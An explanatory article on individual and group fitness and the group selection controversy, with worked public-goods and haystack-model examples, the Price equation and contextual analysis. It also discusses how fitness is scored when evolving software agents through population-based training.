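# Individual and group fitness in evolving agent populations, and the group selection controversy

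## Fitness, groups and free-riding: the terms and one worked example

Individual fitness is how well one member of an evolving population reproduces compared with the others, and group fitness is how well a whole group does. The two can conflict, because a member that works for its group may leave fewer offspring than an idle neighbour, even though groups of workers outgrow groups of idlers. Biologists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether selection between groups can outweigh selection within them, a dispute known as the group selection controversy. Engineers who evolve robots or software agents face a related problem, but they write the fitness rule themselves and can score an agent on its own results, its team's or everyone's.

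### Fitness, altruism and free-riding

In biology, an organism's fitness is its expected number of offspring, which can differ from the number it actually has. A healthy animal killed by lightning before it breeds had high fitness but left no offspring. Some authors instead define fitness as the actual number, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection*, the choice of definition can affect whether a behaviour counts as altruistic.

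In biology, an organism behaves altruistically when it raises the fitness of others and lowers its own, whether or not it intends to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the example of a vervet monkey that makes an alarm call when it sees a predator. The call warns the monkey's companions but draws the predator's attention to the caller. A monkey that stays silent still hears the others' calls and runs less risk. It is a free-rider, because it shares in a group benefit without helping to produce it. Free-riders get the same benefit as the altruists around them without lowering their own fitness, so they leave more offspring. A single free-riding mutant is enough to start the decline of altruism in a group that otherwise consists entirely of altruists.

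Gains and losses in fitness have to be counted over a whole lifetime. A vampire bat that regurgitates blood for a hungry companion, and gets blood back on a later night when it has failed to feed, may gain more fitness over its lifetime than it loses.

The public-goods game reduces this kind of situation to a few numbers. Each of *n* players may pay a cost *c* into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor *r* and divides it equally among all *n* players, whether or not they paid. If *k* players pay, everyone receives *rck*/*n*, and the payers end up *c* worse off than the rest. A payer's own contribution returns only *rc*/*n* to it. If *r* is smaller than *n*, this is less than *c*, so each player does better by not paying, whatever the others do. A group where everyone pays still does better than a group where nobody does, as long as *r* is larger than 1.

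*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) uses a computer game called Cleanup that has the same tension. Five agents collect apples in a field and earn one point per apple. The apples grow only if some of them keep a separate aquifer clear of waste. Cleaning earns no points and requires leaving the field, so an agent that never leaves is free-riding on the cleaners.

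Whether a contributor gains or loses depends on group size. With a multiplier of 5 and a hundred players, a contribution of 1 returns 0.05 to the contributor, who is down by 0.95. With four players, the same contribution returns 1.25 to each of them. The contributor is 0.25 better off than if it had contributed nothing, although its three partners each gain more. Biologists call this weak altruism, because the actor loses only relative to its companions. Strong altruism, which is what "altruism" usually means, lowers the actor's own number of offspring. Biologists disagree about whether weak altruism is altruism at all, and many regard it as self-interest that also benefits others.

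### Two groups of a hundred

An example shows how the share of cooperators can fall in every group and still rise in the population as a whole. A population of 200 is split into two groups of 100, with 80 cooperators in Group A and 20 in Group B. Each group plays the public-goods game, in which each cooperator contributes 1 and the multiplier is 5. Baseline fitness is 10, so a member's fitness is 10, plus 5 times the share of cooperators in its group, minus 1 if it cooperates. For simplicity, each member leaves exactly that number of offspring, all of its own type, and then dies.

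| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Fitness of a cooperator | 10 + 4 − 1 = 13 | 10 + 1 − 1 = 10 | 12.4 on average |
| Fitness of a free-rider | 10 + 4 = 14 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 11.6 on average |
| Offspring of cooperators | 1,040 | 200 | 1,240 |
| Offspring of free-riders | 280 | 880 | 1,160 |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

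The example simplifies one by the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson. *The Evolution of Altruism* (Gildenhuys, 2003) sets out their original line by line. In Sober and Wilson's version, a cooperator's contribution goes only to the 99 others, and the final shares are slightly lower, at 78.7%, 18.4% and 51.6%.

In both groups a free-rider leaves one more offspring than a cooperator does, and in both groups the cooperators' share drops. This is within-group selection: some members of a group out-reproduce other members. But Group A, where most of the cooperators live, has 1,320 offspring to Group B's 1,080. That is between-group selection, with some groups contributing more offspring than others. Half of the parents lived in Group A, and 55% of the offspring do. If the two groups had grown equally, the same declines inside them would have left cooperators at 48.7%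 overall. (Biologists have ways of measuring the two components separately.)

Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. An association that holds in every part of a population can disappear or reverse in the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) cites early Covid-19 figures in which the fatality rate was higher in Italy than in China overall, yet higher in China within every age group. This can happen because an overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in the parts, and the weights can differ between the things being compared. Here the good conditions in Group A have 80% of the weight in the cooperators' average fitness of 12.4, because 80% of cooperators live there, but only 20% in the free-riders' average of 11.6. A reversal can occur only if group membership is associated with both the trait and the outcome, as membership of Group A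 is with cooperating and with having many offspring. If each group had started with 50 cooperators, both averages would have had the same weights and no reversal could have occurred.

Gildenhuys objects to calling this reversal Simpson's paradox. In the textbook case, the graduate school at Berkeley accepted a smaller proportion of women than of men because women applied to departments that were harder to get into, and being a woman had no effect on anyone's chances within a department. Cooperation, by contrast, does affect reproduction, and it is the reason Group A's members do better on average. The objection is a fair warning against reading the example as a statistical illusion, but the arithmetic still holds, and the reversal fits the statistical definition whatever its cause.

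In the same table, the average cooperator lives in a group with 68% cooperators (80% of cooperators are in the group where the share is 0.8, and 20% are in the group where it is 0.2), and the average free-rider lives in a group with 32%. This gap of 36 percentage points measures assortment, which is how much more often cooperators meet other cooperators than they would by chance. Kinship is one common cause of assortment. In this game, the gap gives cooperators 5 × 0.36 = 1.8 extra offspring, and cooperating reduces their offspring by 1, so they have more offspring on average than free-riders. With a milder split of 70 cooperators in one group and 30 in the other, the gap is 16 points and adds only 0.8 offspring, so the cooperators' overall share falls from 50% to 49.6%.

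Even the original gain is temporary if the groups never exchange members and keep growing under the same rule. (The populations soon become unrealistically large, but only the proportions matter.) For a while, Group A's faster growth keeps raising the cooperators' overall share, which peaks at about 59% in the eighth generation. But free-riders are gaining share inside Group A the whole time. Once Group A makes up nearly the whole population, its faster growth can barely raise the cooperators' overall share, and the free-riders' gains inside it determine the outcome. Cooperators are back below 50% by the eighteenth generation and then dwindle towards zero.

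*Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (Kramer and Meunier, 2016) explains that periodic mixing can prevent this. But mixing helps only if some process keeps bringing cooperators together, so that the new groups also differ in their share of cooperators. If the 2,400 offspring merge and then divide into two groups with 51.7% cooperators each, the share drops to 49.6% in a single generation, erasing the whole gain.

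Kramer and Meunier distinguish two meanings of "group fitness". In multilevel selection 1 (MLS1), researchers track the frequency of individual traits in a population that lives in groups, and a group's fitness is the average or total fitness of its members. In the example, the average is 13.2 for Group A and 10.8 for Group B. In multilevel selection 2 (MLS2), researchers track the frequency of different kinds of group, and a group's fitness is its expected number of daughter groups. The example contains no group selection in this second sense, because neither group founds another.

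### Learning inside evolution

A vervet monkey's fitness is the number of offspring it can expect to have, given its environment and the animals it lives with. In artificial evolution, by contrast, a designer chooses how to score fitness, and a program copies the agents that score well. The designer can base the score on anything measurable, including the results of other agents.

Many artificial agents also learn between rounds of copying. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts the weights of its neural network to get more reward in future. This learning is the inner loop. Evolution is the outer loop, which copies and alters agents between periods of learning. Wang and colleagues describe learning as happening on a fast time-scale and evolution on a slow one.

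One such outer loop is population-based training (PBT), which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues described in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). It starts with a population of agents, between 10 and 80 in the paper's reinforcement-learning experiments. Each agent has its own initial weights and hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings of the learning process, such as the learning rate, which governs how far the weights move at each update. In one version of the method, every agent then goes through the following cycle.

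1. Train: the agent learns from reward for a while, typically one to ten million steps of play.
2. Score: the program averages the agent's reward over its last ten episodes. This average is its fitness.
3. Copy: the program ranks the population by fitness. If the agent is in the bottom 20%, it loses its weights and hyperparameters and receives those of an agent drawn at random from the top 20%.
4. Perturb: the program multiplies each copied hyperparameter by either 1.2 or 0.8, at random. The weights stay as they were in the original, and training resumes.

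Agents outside the bottom fifth keep training. Each agent reaches the copying step in its own time, so there are no generations. When training ends, the designer keeps the agent with the highest score. Unlike a monkey's genes, which do not carry what the monkey learned, the copied weights contain everything the better agent has learned so far. Wang and colleagues call this Lamarckian inheritance, after the older theory that animals pass on traits they acquire in life.

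The score in the outer loop can differ from the reward in the inner loop, although Jaderberg and colleagues add that the two should be correlated. In their toy problem, the true score is 1.2 − (*x*² + *y*²), which is highest when *x* and *y* are both zero. Two learners start from *x* = *y* = 0.9, and neither can learn from the true score. One learns from a signal that depends only on *x*, and the other from a signal that depends only on *y*. Left alone, each drives its own variable to zero, leaves the other unchanged, and gets stuck at a true score of about 0.4. With PBT, the program checks the true score every four steps, gives the weaker learner the stronger one's solution and slightly alters the direction in which it learns. The pair then reaches the maximum. So the outer loop can push a population towards a goal that no member is directly learning to pursue, and a group's welfare could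 be such a goal.

PBT also favours the short term, because it compares scores at the moment of copying. This greedy process can hurt later performance, according to *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021). Good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training before lowering it, and PBT may discard an agent whose settings would have improved its score only later. Behaviour that lowers an agent's score now but brings a benefit after the next round of copying is presumably at risk of being discarded too.

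### Whose results go into the score

Suppose the 200 members of the worked example are software agents and their fitness values are the points they earned. If the designer uses individual fitness, each agent's score is its own points, so free-riders score 14 and cooperators 13 in Group A, while free-riders score 11 and cooperators 10 in Group B. With team fitness, each agent receives its group's average, which is 13.2 for all 100 agents in Group A and 10.8 for all 100 in Group B. With whole-population fitness, all 200 agents score 12, and the program has nothing to rank unless it can compare this population with others.

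In a homogeneous team, all members share one genome or policy (the rule by which an agent chooses its actions). In a heterogeneous team, they differ. Group A is heterogeneous, and under team fitness its 20 free-riders get the same 13.2 as its 80 cooperators. The problem of working out how much each member contributed to a shared result is called credit assignment. A designer can also use more than one fitness rule. Wang and colleagues, for example, score one part of each agent on that agent's own return and another part on the return of all the players in the game.

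The agents behave identically under all three rules, but the program copies different agents under each. A designer needs to know which rule lets cooperation spread and how much information about individual merit that rule discards.

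## The 1960s dispute and the haystack model

Charles Darwin noticed the conflict between individual and group advantage when he wrote about the origins of human morality. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he argued that a high moral standard gives a man "slight or no advantage" over others in his own tribe, but that a rise in the general standard gives "an immense advantage to one tribe over another". He wrote that a tribe whose members were always ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes, and that this would be natural selection. Cooper and Wallace (2001) observe in *Group Selection and the Evolution of Altruism* that later writers usually quote this remark just before attacking group selection. Even these critics tend to accept that group selection would explain altruism if it worked.

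For decades, few biologists examined whether animals evolve to do what is good for their group or species. According to *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology* (Wilson and Wilson, 2008), the founders of mathematical population genetics saw the problem but gave it little space, and many other biologists simply assumed that animals do evolve this way.

### Wynne-Edwards and the restraint of breeding

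The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards turned this loose assumption into a theory in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962). He wanted to explain why most animal populations do not breed until they exhaust their food, even though they could, which he called the population problem. *Three Perspectives on Multilevel Selection* (Dimond, 2014) describes his answer as the idea that animals regulate their own numbers through social behaviour. Territories and dominance hierarchies keep some adults from breeding. Mass gatherings, which he called epideictic displays, let animals see how crowded they are, so that they can breed less when numbers are high. On this account, populations in which these mechanisms failed exhausted their food and died out, leaving the populations that regulated their numbers.

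Wynne-Edwards drew his observations from a vast range of species. For communal roosting he relied mainly on starlings and rooks, according to *The functions of communal displays* (1963), an early critique. It points out that communal roosts are generally well protected from predators and bad weather, which gives each bird its own reason to roost there. It also cites the brambling, a finch whose roosts can hold several million birds, as a case where the kind of regulation Wynne-Edwards proposed is impossible.

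Even where the observations were right, they did not show how the behaviour had evolved. Brown's *Territorial Behavior and Population Regulation in Birds* separates the idea that territorial behaviour limits many bird populations from the theory, often added to it, that territoriality evolved because it limits them. Wynne-Edwards knew that an animal that ignored the restraint could out-breed its neighbours, but he assumed that selection between groups would usually prevail. Wilson and Wilson, who are sympathetic to group selection, complain that he did not weigh the two levels of selection against each other in any particular case.

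David Lack, an Oxford ornithologist, had already explained small families without group selection. The reference entry *Lack, David Lambert* describes his theory that natural selection sets clutch size at the number of eggs that yields the most young surviving to independence. Suppose a pair of birds with five chicks can feed them well enough for four to survive, while a pair with eight spreads the food so thinly that only three do. The first pair leaves more surviving offspring, even though its smaller brood looks like restraint.

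Lack's account and Wynne-Edwards's make different predictions about a nest to which someone adds eggs. If the parents were holding back for the good of the group, they should be able to raise more young than they normally do. If they were already doing the best they could for themselves, the extra eggs should bring them no gain. (The cost may also show up later, if parents exhausted by a large brood are less likely to breed again.)

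### Williams's three arguments

George C. Williams, an American evolutionary biologist, made the broadest attack in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). He agreed that only selection between groups could produce adaptations for the good of the group, and that selection within groups would oppose it. But he argued that such adaptations "do not, in fact, exist". By a group he meant individuals that need not be closely related, so his claim did not cover families.

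One of Williams's arguments was parsimony. If selection among individuals is enough to explain a behaviour, biologists should not also bring in selection among groups. *Evolution of Social Behavior* (Bergstrom, 2002) gives examples of how Williams applied this to Wynne-Edwards's evidence. An animal may do best for itself by having fewer young when the population is dense. It may also gain by defending a territory larger than it needs in a normal year, because the extra land could be critical in a bad one.

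Williams also distinguished a group adaptation, which is a trait that selection has shaped because it helps the group, from a fortuitous group benefit. His well-known example is a herd of deer. If every deer runs fast, the herd loses few members to predators. But each deer runs fast to save itself, and the herd's low losses are a by-product. Evidence that a trait benefits a group is therefore not enough to show that the trait is a group adaptation.

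His remaining argument was that individuals are born and die much faster than groups form and die out, so selection within groups acts many times for each round of selection between them. Suppose that free-riders leave 1% more offspring per generation than the cooperators in their group. After a hundred generations, the ratio of free-riders to cooperators has risen 2.7-fold. If groups die out and are replaced only once in that time, that single round of replacement has to undo the entire change.

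Only the turnover argument is empirical, in that field biologists could test its premises directly by measuring how long groups last and how fast free-riders gain within them. Parsimony is a methodological rule for choosing between explanations when the evidence is inconclusive. The distinction between adaptation and by-product is also methodological, since it specifies what a biologist has to show, although applying it to a real trait requires evidence about how the trait evolved. Williams wrote openly that he was giving reasons for doubting the effectiveness of group selection "a priori". The blog post *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards [updated]* (2012) quotes that phrase in calling the book's treatment of the subject advocacy.

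Wilson and Wilson object that parsimony cannot replace measurement. No ecologist would argue that predation is more likely than competition because it is the simpler hypothesis, and they think biologists should treat individual and group selection the same way when both are plausible. This objection applies only if group selection is plausible. Williams thought it was not, and John Maynard Smith provided the best-known mathematical support for that view.

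### Mice in haystacks

Maynard Smith, a British evolutionary biologist, discussed Wynne-Edwards's book one evening in Oxford with Lack and two other zoologists. In an interview with Web of Stories, he recalled that all four thought the ideas interesting but false. To distinguish these ideas from W. D. Hamilton's new theory of altruism between relatives, they named Hamilton's theory "kin selection". In the paper that followed, *Group Selection and Kin Selection* (1964), Maynard Smith accepted that Wynne-Edwards had argued persuasively for the importance of behaviour in regulating animal numbers, and asked how far group selection was likely to explain that behaviour.

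His model is about an imaginary species of mouse that lives only in haystacks. Some mice are timid altruists that breed less when food runs short, while others are aggressive free-riders that keep eating and breeding. Each year goes as follows.

1. Founding: one fertilised female settles in each haystack. She brings four copies of the gene that controls the behaviour, two of her own and two from her mate.
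2. Isolation: her descendants breed inside the haystack for several generations, and no mouse enters or leaves.
3. Loss of altruists: if even one of the four founding genes was aggressive, the timid gene disappears from that haystack before the season ends. Only haystacks founded with four timid genes stay timid, and they produce more mice than the others.
4. Dispersal: all the mice leave their haystacks and mate across the whole meadow. (Maynard Smith also considered cases in which some females mate before they leave.)
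5. Refounding: fertilised females from the common pool settle in new haystacks, and the cycle starts again.

Maynard Smith based this set-up on three conditions he thought group selection needed, which *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards [updated]* quotes. Groups must be isolated for a time, because timid mice die out in mixed groups. They must have one or a few founders, or no group would ever be entirely timid. Aggressive mice that run out of food must not be able to reach their timid neighbours' food immediately. The model's conditions therefore favour group selection, apart from what happens in mixed haystacks.

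### A version with two founders

The arithmetic is simpler if each mouse carries one copy of the gene and two mice, drawn at random, found each haystack. Bergstrom shows that a version like this is mathematically equivalent to the original, because in the original every haystack is entirely timid or entirely aggressive by the end of the season. Every mouse that leaves therefore carries two identical copies of the gene, so the female and her mate count as two founders, each of a single type.

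Let *p* be the share of altruists among the founders. Then a share *p*² of haystacks get two altruists, 2*p*(1 − *p*) get one of each type, and (1 − *p*)² get two free-riders. Count the output of an ordinary haystack as 1, and let a haystack with two altruist founders produce *K*. The altruists that disperse come only from these haystacks and add up to *Kp*². Everything else produces free-riders, which add up to 1 − *p*². Altruists increase if the ratio of altruists to free-riders is higher after the season than before it:

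*Kp*²/(1 − *p*²) > *p*/(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *K* > (1 + *p*)/*p*.

The table applies this to a hundred haystacks, with *K* set at 3.

| | Altruists start at 50% | Altruists start at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Haystacks with two altruists | 25 | 1 |
| Mixed haystacks | 50 | 18 |
| Haystacks with two free-riders | 25 | 81 |
| Output of altruists | 75 | 3 |
| Output of free-riders | 75 | 99 |
| Altruists after one season | 50% | 2.9% |
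| *K* above which altruists increase | 3 | 11 |

When altruists are rare, nearly all of them share a haystack with a free-rider and leave no descendants. At a frequency of 1%, *K* would have to exceed 101 for altruism to spread. Even when almost every mouse is an altruist, *K* must be above 2, because a free-rider paired with an altruist takes over the whole haystack, while an altruist in its place would get half of a more productive one. *A Mathematical Model for Altruism in Haystacks* (Taylor and Wilson, 1988) reports the same result for the original model: unless many females mate before leaving, altruism needs a two-fold advantage and must already be common.

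With *K* at 3, the population has a tipping point at 50% altruists. If altruists start at 60%, they rise to 62.8% in one season and eventually take over, whereas if they start at 40%, they fall to 36.4% and eventually disappear. So the model allows a population of altruists to persist, but it doesn't explain how altruism could become common.

How large *K* must be for altruists to increase depends strongly on the number of founders. If a single mouse founds each haystack, no haystack is mixed, and altruists increase whenever *K* is above 1, however rare they are. With four independent founders and altruists at 50%, *K* would have to exceed 15. Mating inside the haystack before dispersal helps altruists because it pairs founders of the same type. In the two-founder version, if a share *m* of founders pair with their own type and the rest pair at random, very rare altruists increase when *K*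 is above 1/*m*. This threshold is 2 if half of the founders pair with their own type, and 10 if a tenth do.

### When altruists survive in mixed haystacks

The model's harshest assumption is that altruists always vanish from mixed haystacks. The definition of altruism doesn't require this. How quickly the altruists' share falls depends on how much altruism lowers their own fitness and raises that of others, and a season may end before they are gone. D. S. Wilson, who has spent much of his career defending group selection, argues in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 8* that this assumption fatally biased the model.

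Relaxing it can change the answer completely. Suppose that a haystack founded by two free-riders produces 100 mice, one founded by a free-rider and an altruist produces 140, and one founded by two altruists produces 180. Suppose also that altruists still make up 40% of a mixed haystack when the mice disperse. An altruist paired with a free-rider then has 56 descendants, which is fewer than its partner's 84 but more than the 50 a free-rider would have had in its place. An altruist paired with another altruist has 90, where a free-rider would have had 84. Altruists therefore increase from any starting frequency, although *K* is only 1.8, which is too low at every frequency in the harsh version. If their share of the mixed haystack drops to 30% instead, altruism disappears, because a free-rider has more descendants than an altruist would with either partner (50 against 42 with a free-rider,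 and 98 against 90 with an altruist).

Bergstrom proves more generally that when founders come together at random, cooperation can last only if the game between them is not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone gains from mutual cooperation, but each player always does better by defecting. In the favourable case above, an altruist founder has more descendants than it would have had as a free-rider, whoever its partner is, so its behaviour is only weak altruism when measured over the whole season.

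Wilson's 1987 revision of the haystack model kept the single fertilised female and the several generations of isolation, but let the cost to the altruist and the benefit to others determine how fast altruists declined and how much faster their groups grew. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 9* gives the example of a haystack founded by one altruistic and three selfish genes. After ten generations, the altruistic gene might have fallen from 25% to 8% instead of to zero, and the haystack might be 40% more productive than an entirely selfish one.

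With those figures alone, a rare altruistic gene would still decline. Eight per cent of 1.4 times a selfish haystack's output is 0.11 of that output, whereas each of the four founding genes in a selfish haystack accounts for 0.25 of it. To break even at that productivity, the altruistic gene would have to keep about 18% of the haystack. Surviving in mixed groups helps altruism, but whether it helps enough depends on the gene's share of the group and the group's productivity.

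In Wilson's simulations it often did. In a version that Taylor and Wilson describe, altruism became common once the benefit to others was about 1.8 times the cost if no females mated before leaving, or about 1.4 times if half did. Wilson also reported that altruism could spread from a low starting frequency, and that group selection remained a significant force when groups lasted 10 or 15 generations. This last finding weakens the turnover argument. Free-riders gain ground in every generation of isolation, but groups with more altruists also grow faster. The differences between groups therefore compound too, as they did for a while in the two groups of a hundred.

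The thresholds are less striking compared with the threshold for ordinary siblings, which Taylor and Wilson put at 2. Each haystack begins as one female's family, and the extra generations lower that figure only modestly. Williams had explicitly excluded families from his claim. The 1987 model therefore refutes Maynard Smith's conclusion from his haystack model much more clearly than it refutes Williams.

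Dan Cohen and Ilan Eshel generalised the haystack model in 1976, as Bergstrom recounts, although Wilson has written that nobody thought to modify it before he did. Their version allowed groups of any size, and cooperators declined gradually in mixed groups. When groups broke up quickly, cooperation survived only if each cooperator's own share of the benefit exceeded the cost of cooperating. When groups lasted long enough, a population of cooperators could resist free-riders even if that share was smaller than the cost, because a free-rider's descendants eventually filled its group and slowed their own growth. A population of free-riders was also stable, so the model did not explain how cooperation starts.

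Cooper and Wallace address another weakness. Maynard Smith still wrote in 1993 that the problem was to explain how a group comes to consist wholly of altruists. Cooper and Wallace simulated groups isolated for several generations and added mutations, which keep groups from staying purely altruistic. Altruism could still survive, depending on group size, the ratio of benefit to cost and the length of isolation.

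### What the rejection rested on

By the late 1960s most biologists had accepted the critics' case, and part of it has held up well. A benefit to the group does not explain why a trait evolved, and anyone who proposes group selection has to say what stops free-riders from taking over. Wynne-Edwards had no mechanism that would stop them. Wilson and Wilson agree with Williams on this logic and call the earlier habit of ignoring it naive.

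It is less clear whether the haystack model was a fair test of Wynne-Edwards's theory. He replied in 1964 that with more realistic assumptions about how long groups last, the same model would favour groups that conserve their food. Gregory Pollock argued in 1989 that the critics had refuted a position Wynne-Edwards never held, since he wrote about animals spread continuously over an area, not sealed groups. *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards [updated]* replies that Maynard Smith was describing what the theory needed, whatever its author had assumed. In any case, Wynne-Edwards himself had written of "more or less isolated populations".

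Wynne-Edwards's theory and the haystack model also define a group's success differently. Wynne-Edwards's populations die out or survive and spread, which makes his theory a case of MLS2. In the haystack model, all the mice return to a common pool, and the model tracks the frequency of two types of mouse, which makes it a case of MLS1. In 1976 Maynard Smith conceded that he should have said in 1964 that group selection requires some groups to go extinct and others to reproduce. He still insisted that groups had to be partly isolated, and either small or refounded from time to time by a few individuals.

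Later work has cast doubt on the need for sealed groups. Wilson and Wilson describe a 2004 simulation in which consumers live on a grid, signal when they are crowded and breed less in response. Cheats ignore the signal and breed as fast as they can. They do well locally until they exhaust their food and die out, while more restrained consumers persist elsewhere, even though no barriers divide the grid into groups. The simulation shows that the kind of restraint Wynne-Edwards proposed can evolve, but it is not evidence that starlings or rooks practise it.

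The critics' stronger claim, that selection between groups is almost always too weak to matter, went beyond their evidence. A few simple models and plausible individual-level explanations of many behaviours supported it, but nobody had compared the two levels of selection in a range of real species. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) describes the outcome as a view that group selection needs restrictive conditions, such as small groups, little migration and high relatedness. Fieldwork is needed to find out how often these conditions occur in nature. Williams came closest to a real test when he said that female-biased sex ratios would be evidence for group selection. Biologists later found many such ratios, and by the 1990s he had moved back towards accepting selection at more than one level.

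## Measuring selection within and between groups

Biologists have to measure selection within groups and selection between groups on the same scale to compare them. W. D. Hamilton at first thought biologists should be wary of group selection because nobody had worked out its mathematics. George Price worked it out in papers published in 1970 and 1972. As Sober recounts in *A Philosopher Looks at the Units of Selection* (2008), Hamilton then withdrew his rejection of group selection and recognised that his own work on altruism between relatives involved it.

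Biologists still use Price's method, along with a later alternative called contextual analysis. Thies and Watson (2019), in *Identifying causes of social evolution*, warn that the two methods can give different results for the same population.

### The Price equation

The Price equation describes how the average of a trait changes from parents to offspring. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) derives it from definitions and a little algebra. Each parent is labelled by a number, *i*.

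- *zᵢ* is the parent's trait. If the trait is something a parent either has or lacks, *z* is 1 for having it and 0 for lacking it, and the average of *z* is the share of parents that have it.
- *wᵢ* is the parent's relative fitness, meaning its number of offspring divided by the average number per parent. The average of *w* is therefore 1.
- Δ*zᵢ* is the average trait of the parent's offspring minus the parent's own trait.
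- E( ) is an average over all parents.
- Cov( , ) is a covariance, the average of a product minus the product of the averages. It is positive when parents with a high value of one quantity tend to have a high value of the other.

The derivation takes three steps.

1. Each parent counts towards the offspring's average in proportion to its relative fitness. That average is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)), which equals E(*wz*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).
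2. Subtracting the parents' average, E(*z*), gives the change: E(*wz*) − E(*z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).
3. Because E(*w*) is 1, E(*z*) is the same as E(*w*)E(*z*). The first two terms are then E(*wz*) − E(*w*)E(*z*), which is the covariance of *w* and *z*.

The result is the Price equation:

change in E(*z*) = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

The covariance is the part of the change due to selection. The other term covers transmission, which includes mutation and anything else that makes offspring differ systematically from their parents. In the example with two groups of a hundred, all offspring have their parent's type, so the transmission term is zero. Cooperators have a *z* of 1 and leave 12.4 offspring on average, compared with a population average of 12. E(*wz*) is therefore 0.5 × 12.4/12, or 0.517. Subtracting the cooperators' starting share of 0.5 leaves a covariance of +0.017, which is the rise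 in their share from 50% to 51.7%.

The equation follows from definitions, so it cannot be wrong, and some critics think it is empty for the same reason. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the joke that a football team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to be told that, and that the equation is useful as a general definition of selection, not as a forecast. The worked example supports his point, since the equation accounts for the cooperators' gain in the first generation, but the +0.017 does not show that their share will be falling ten generations later.

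Price's 1972 paper and a 1975 paper by Hamilton extended the equation to a population that lives in groups. Let *zᵢⱼ* and *wᵢⱼ* be the trait and relative fitness of member *i* of group *j*, and let *Zⱼ* and *Wⱼ* be the averages of these for the whole group. A member's distance from the population's average is its distance from its group's average plus the group's distance from the population's average. This holds for the trait and for fitness. When the two sums are multiplied together and averaged over everyone, the mixed products cancel, because distances from a group's own average add up to zero. For groups of equal size, this leaves

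Cov(*w*, *z*) = Cov(*Wⱼ*, *Zⱼ*) + E[Covⱼ(*wᵢⱼ*, *zᵢⱼ*)]

The term Cov(*Wⱼ*, *Zⱼ*) measures between-group selection. It is the covariance, across groups, of average fitness and average trait. To get the other term, which measures within-group selection, one calculates the covariance inside each group and then averages over the groups. If the groups differ in size, larger ones need more weight.

In the example, Group A's average fitness of 13.2 is 1.1 times the population's average, and Group B's 10.8 is 0.9 times. Their shares of cooperators are 0.8 and 0.2. Group A is above the population average by 0.1 in relative fitness and 0.3 in cooperation, and Group B is below it by the same amounts, so the between-group term is 0.1 × 0.3 = +0.030. Inside each group, cooperators leave one offspring fewer than free-riders, a difference in relative fitness of −1/12. For a trait that is either present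 or absent, the covariance is this difference multiplied by the share with the trait and the share without it, which gives −1/12 × 0.8 × 0.2, or −0.013, in both groups. The two terms add up to the observed +0.017.

Price's split uses offspring counts to measure how strong selection was within and between groups in a given generation. When the cooperators' share peaks in the eighth generation, for instance, the two terms are equal and opposite.

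### Contextual analysis

Sober's review gives a simple case that Price's split handles badly. One group has only fast zebras and another has only slow ones, and the fast group is less likely to go extinct. All the variation in fitness is between the groups, so the split counts the whole change as between-group selection. But the fast group may do better only because each fast zebra saves itself, as in Williams's herd of deer.

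In 1987 the biologists Heisler and Damuth proposed contextual analysis, which they borrowed from the social sciences. It treats the group's average as a further trait of each member, and uses regression to separate its effect on fitness from that of the member's own trait:

*wᵢⱼ* = *α* + *β*₁*zᵢⱼ* + *β*₂*Zⱼ* + *eᵢⱼ*

Here *α* is a constant, and *eᵢⱼ* is the part of a member's fitness that the regression does not fit. The coefficient *β*₁ is the expected difference in fitness between two individuals whose own traits differ by one unit but whose groups have the same average trait. The coefficient *β*₂ is the expected difference in fitness between two individuals who have the same trait but whose groups' average traits differ by one unit.

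The regression fits the two-group example exactly. With fitness measured in offspring, *α* is 10, *β*₁ is −1 and *β*₂ is +5. A cooperator leaves one fewer offspring than a free-rider in the same group, and any individual would leave five more in a group made up entirely of cooperators than in a group with none. If a cooperator moved from Group B to Group A, the share of cooperators around it would rise by 0.6 and its fitness would rise by 3, from 10 to 13.

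The coefficients also give another way to split the change due to selection. Substituting the regression into the covariance of fitness and trait produces

*β*₁Var(*z*) + *β*₂Var(*Z*)

where Var(*z*) is the variance of the trait among all individuals and Var(*Z*) is the variance of the group averages. In the example these are 0.25 and 0.09. Dividing by the average fitness of 12 makes the result comparable with Price's. The individual part is −1 × 0.25/12, or −0.0208, and the group part is +5 × 0.09/12, or +0.0375. The sum is again +0.017, but both parts are larger than in Price's split.

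The two results differ because the methods put one quantity, *β*₁Var(*Z*), in different places. The fitness that cooperators give up lowers the average by 0.8 in Group A and by only 0.2 in Group B, because A has more cooperators. Price's between-group term compares the groups' actual averages, so it includes this difference. Contextual analysis counts the whole loss as an effect of the individual's own trait. Here the quantity is −1 × 0.09/12, or −0.0075, which accounts for the difference between +0.0375 and +0.030.

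### Two cases where the methods disagree

In the two-group example, the methods differ only in the amounts they assign to each level. But when fitness depends only on an individual's own trait, they give different answers about whether there is any group selection at all. Suppose 80 of the 100 zebras in one herd are fast, and 20 of the 100 in another. A fast zebra leaves 13 offspring and a slow one 11, whichever herd it lives in. (These figures are unrealistically high, but they keep the average at 12.) The share of fast zebras rises by 0.042. Price's split assigns 0.015 of this to selection between herds, only because one herd has more fast zebras. In contextual analysis *β*₂ is zero, so the whole change is attributed to individual selection.

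Contextual analysis requires variation within groups, so it cannot resolve Sober's more extreme version, in which every zebra in a herd has the same speed. Each zebra's speed then equals its herd's average, and no regression can separate the effects of the two.

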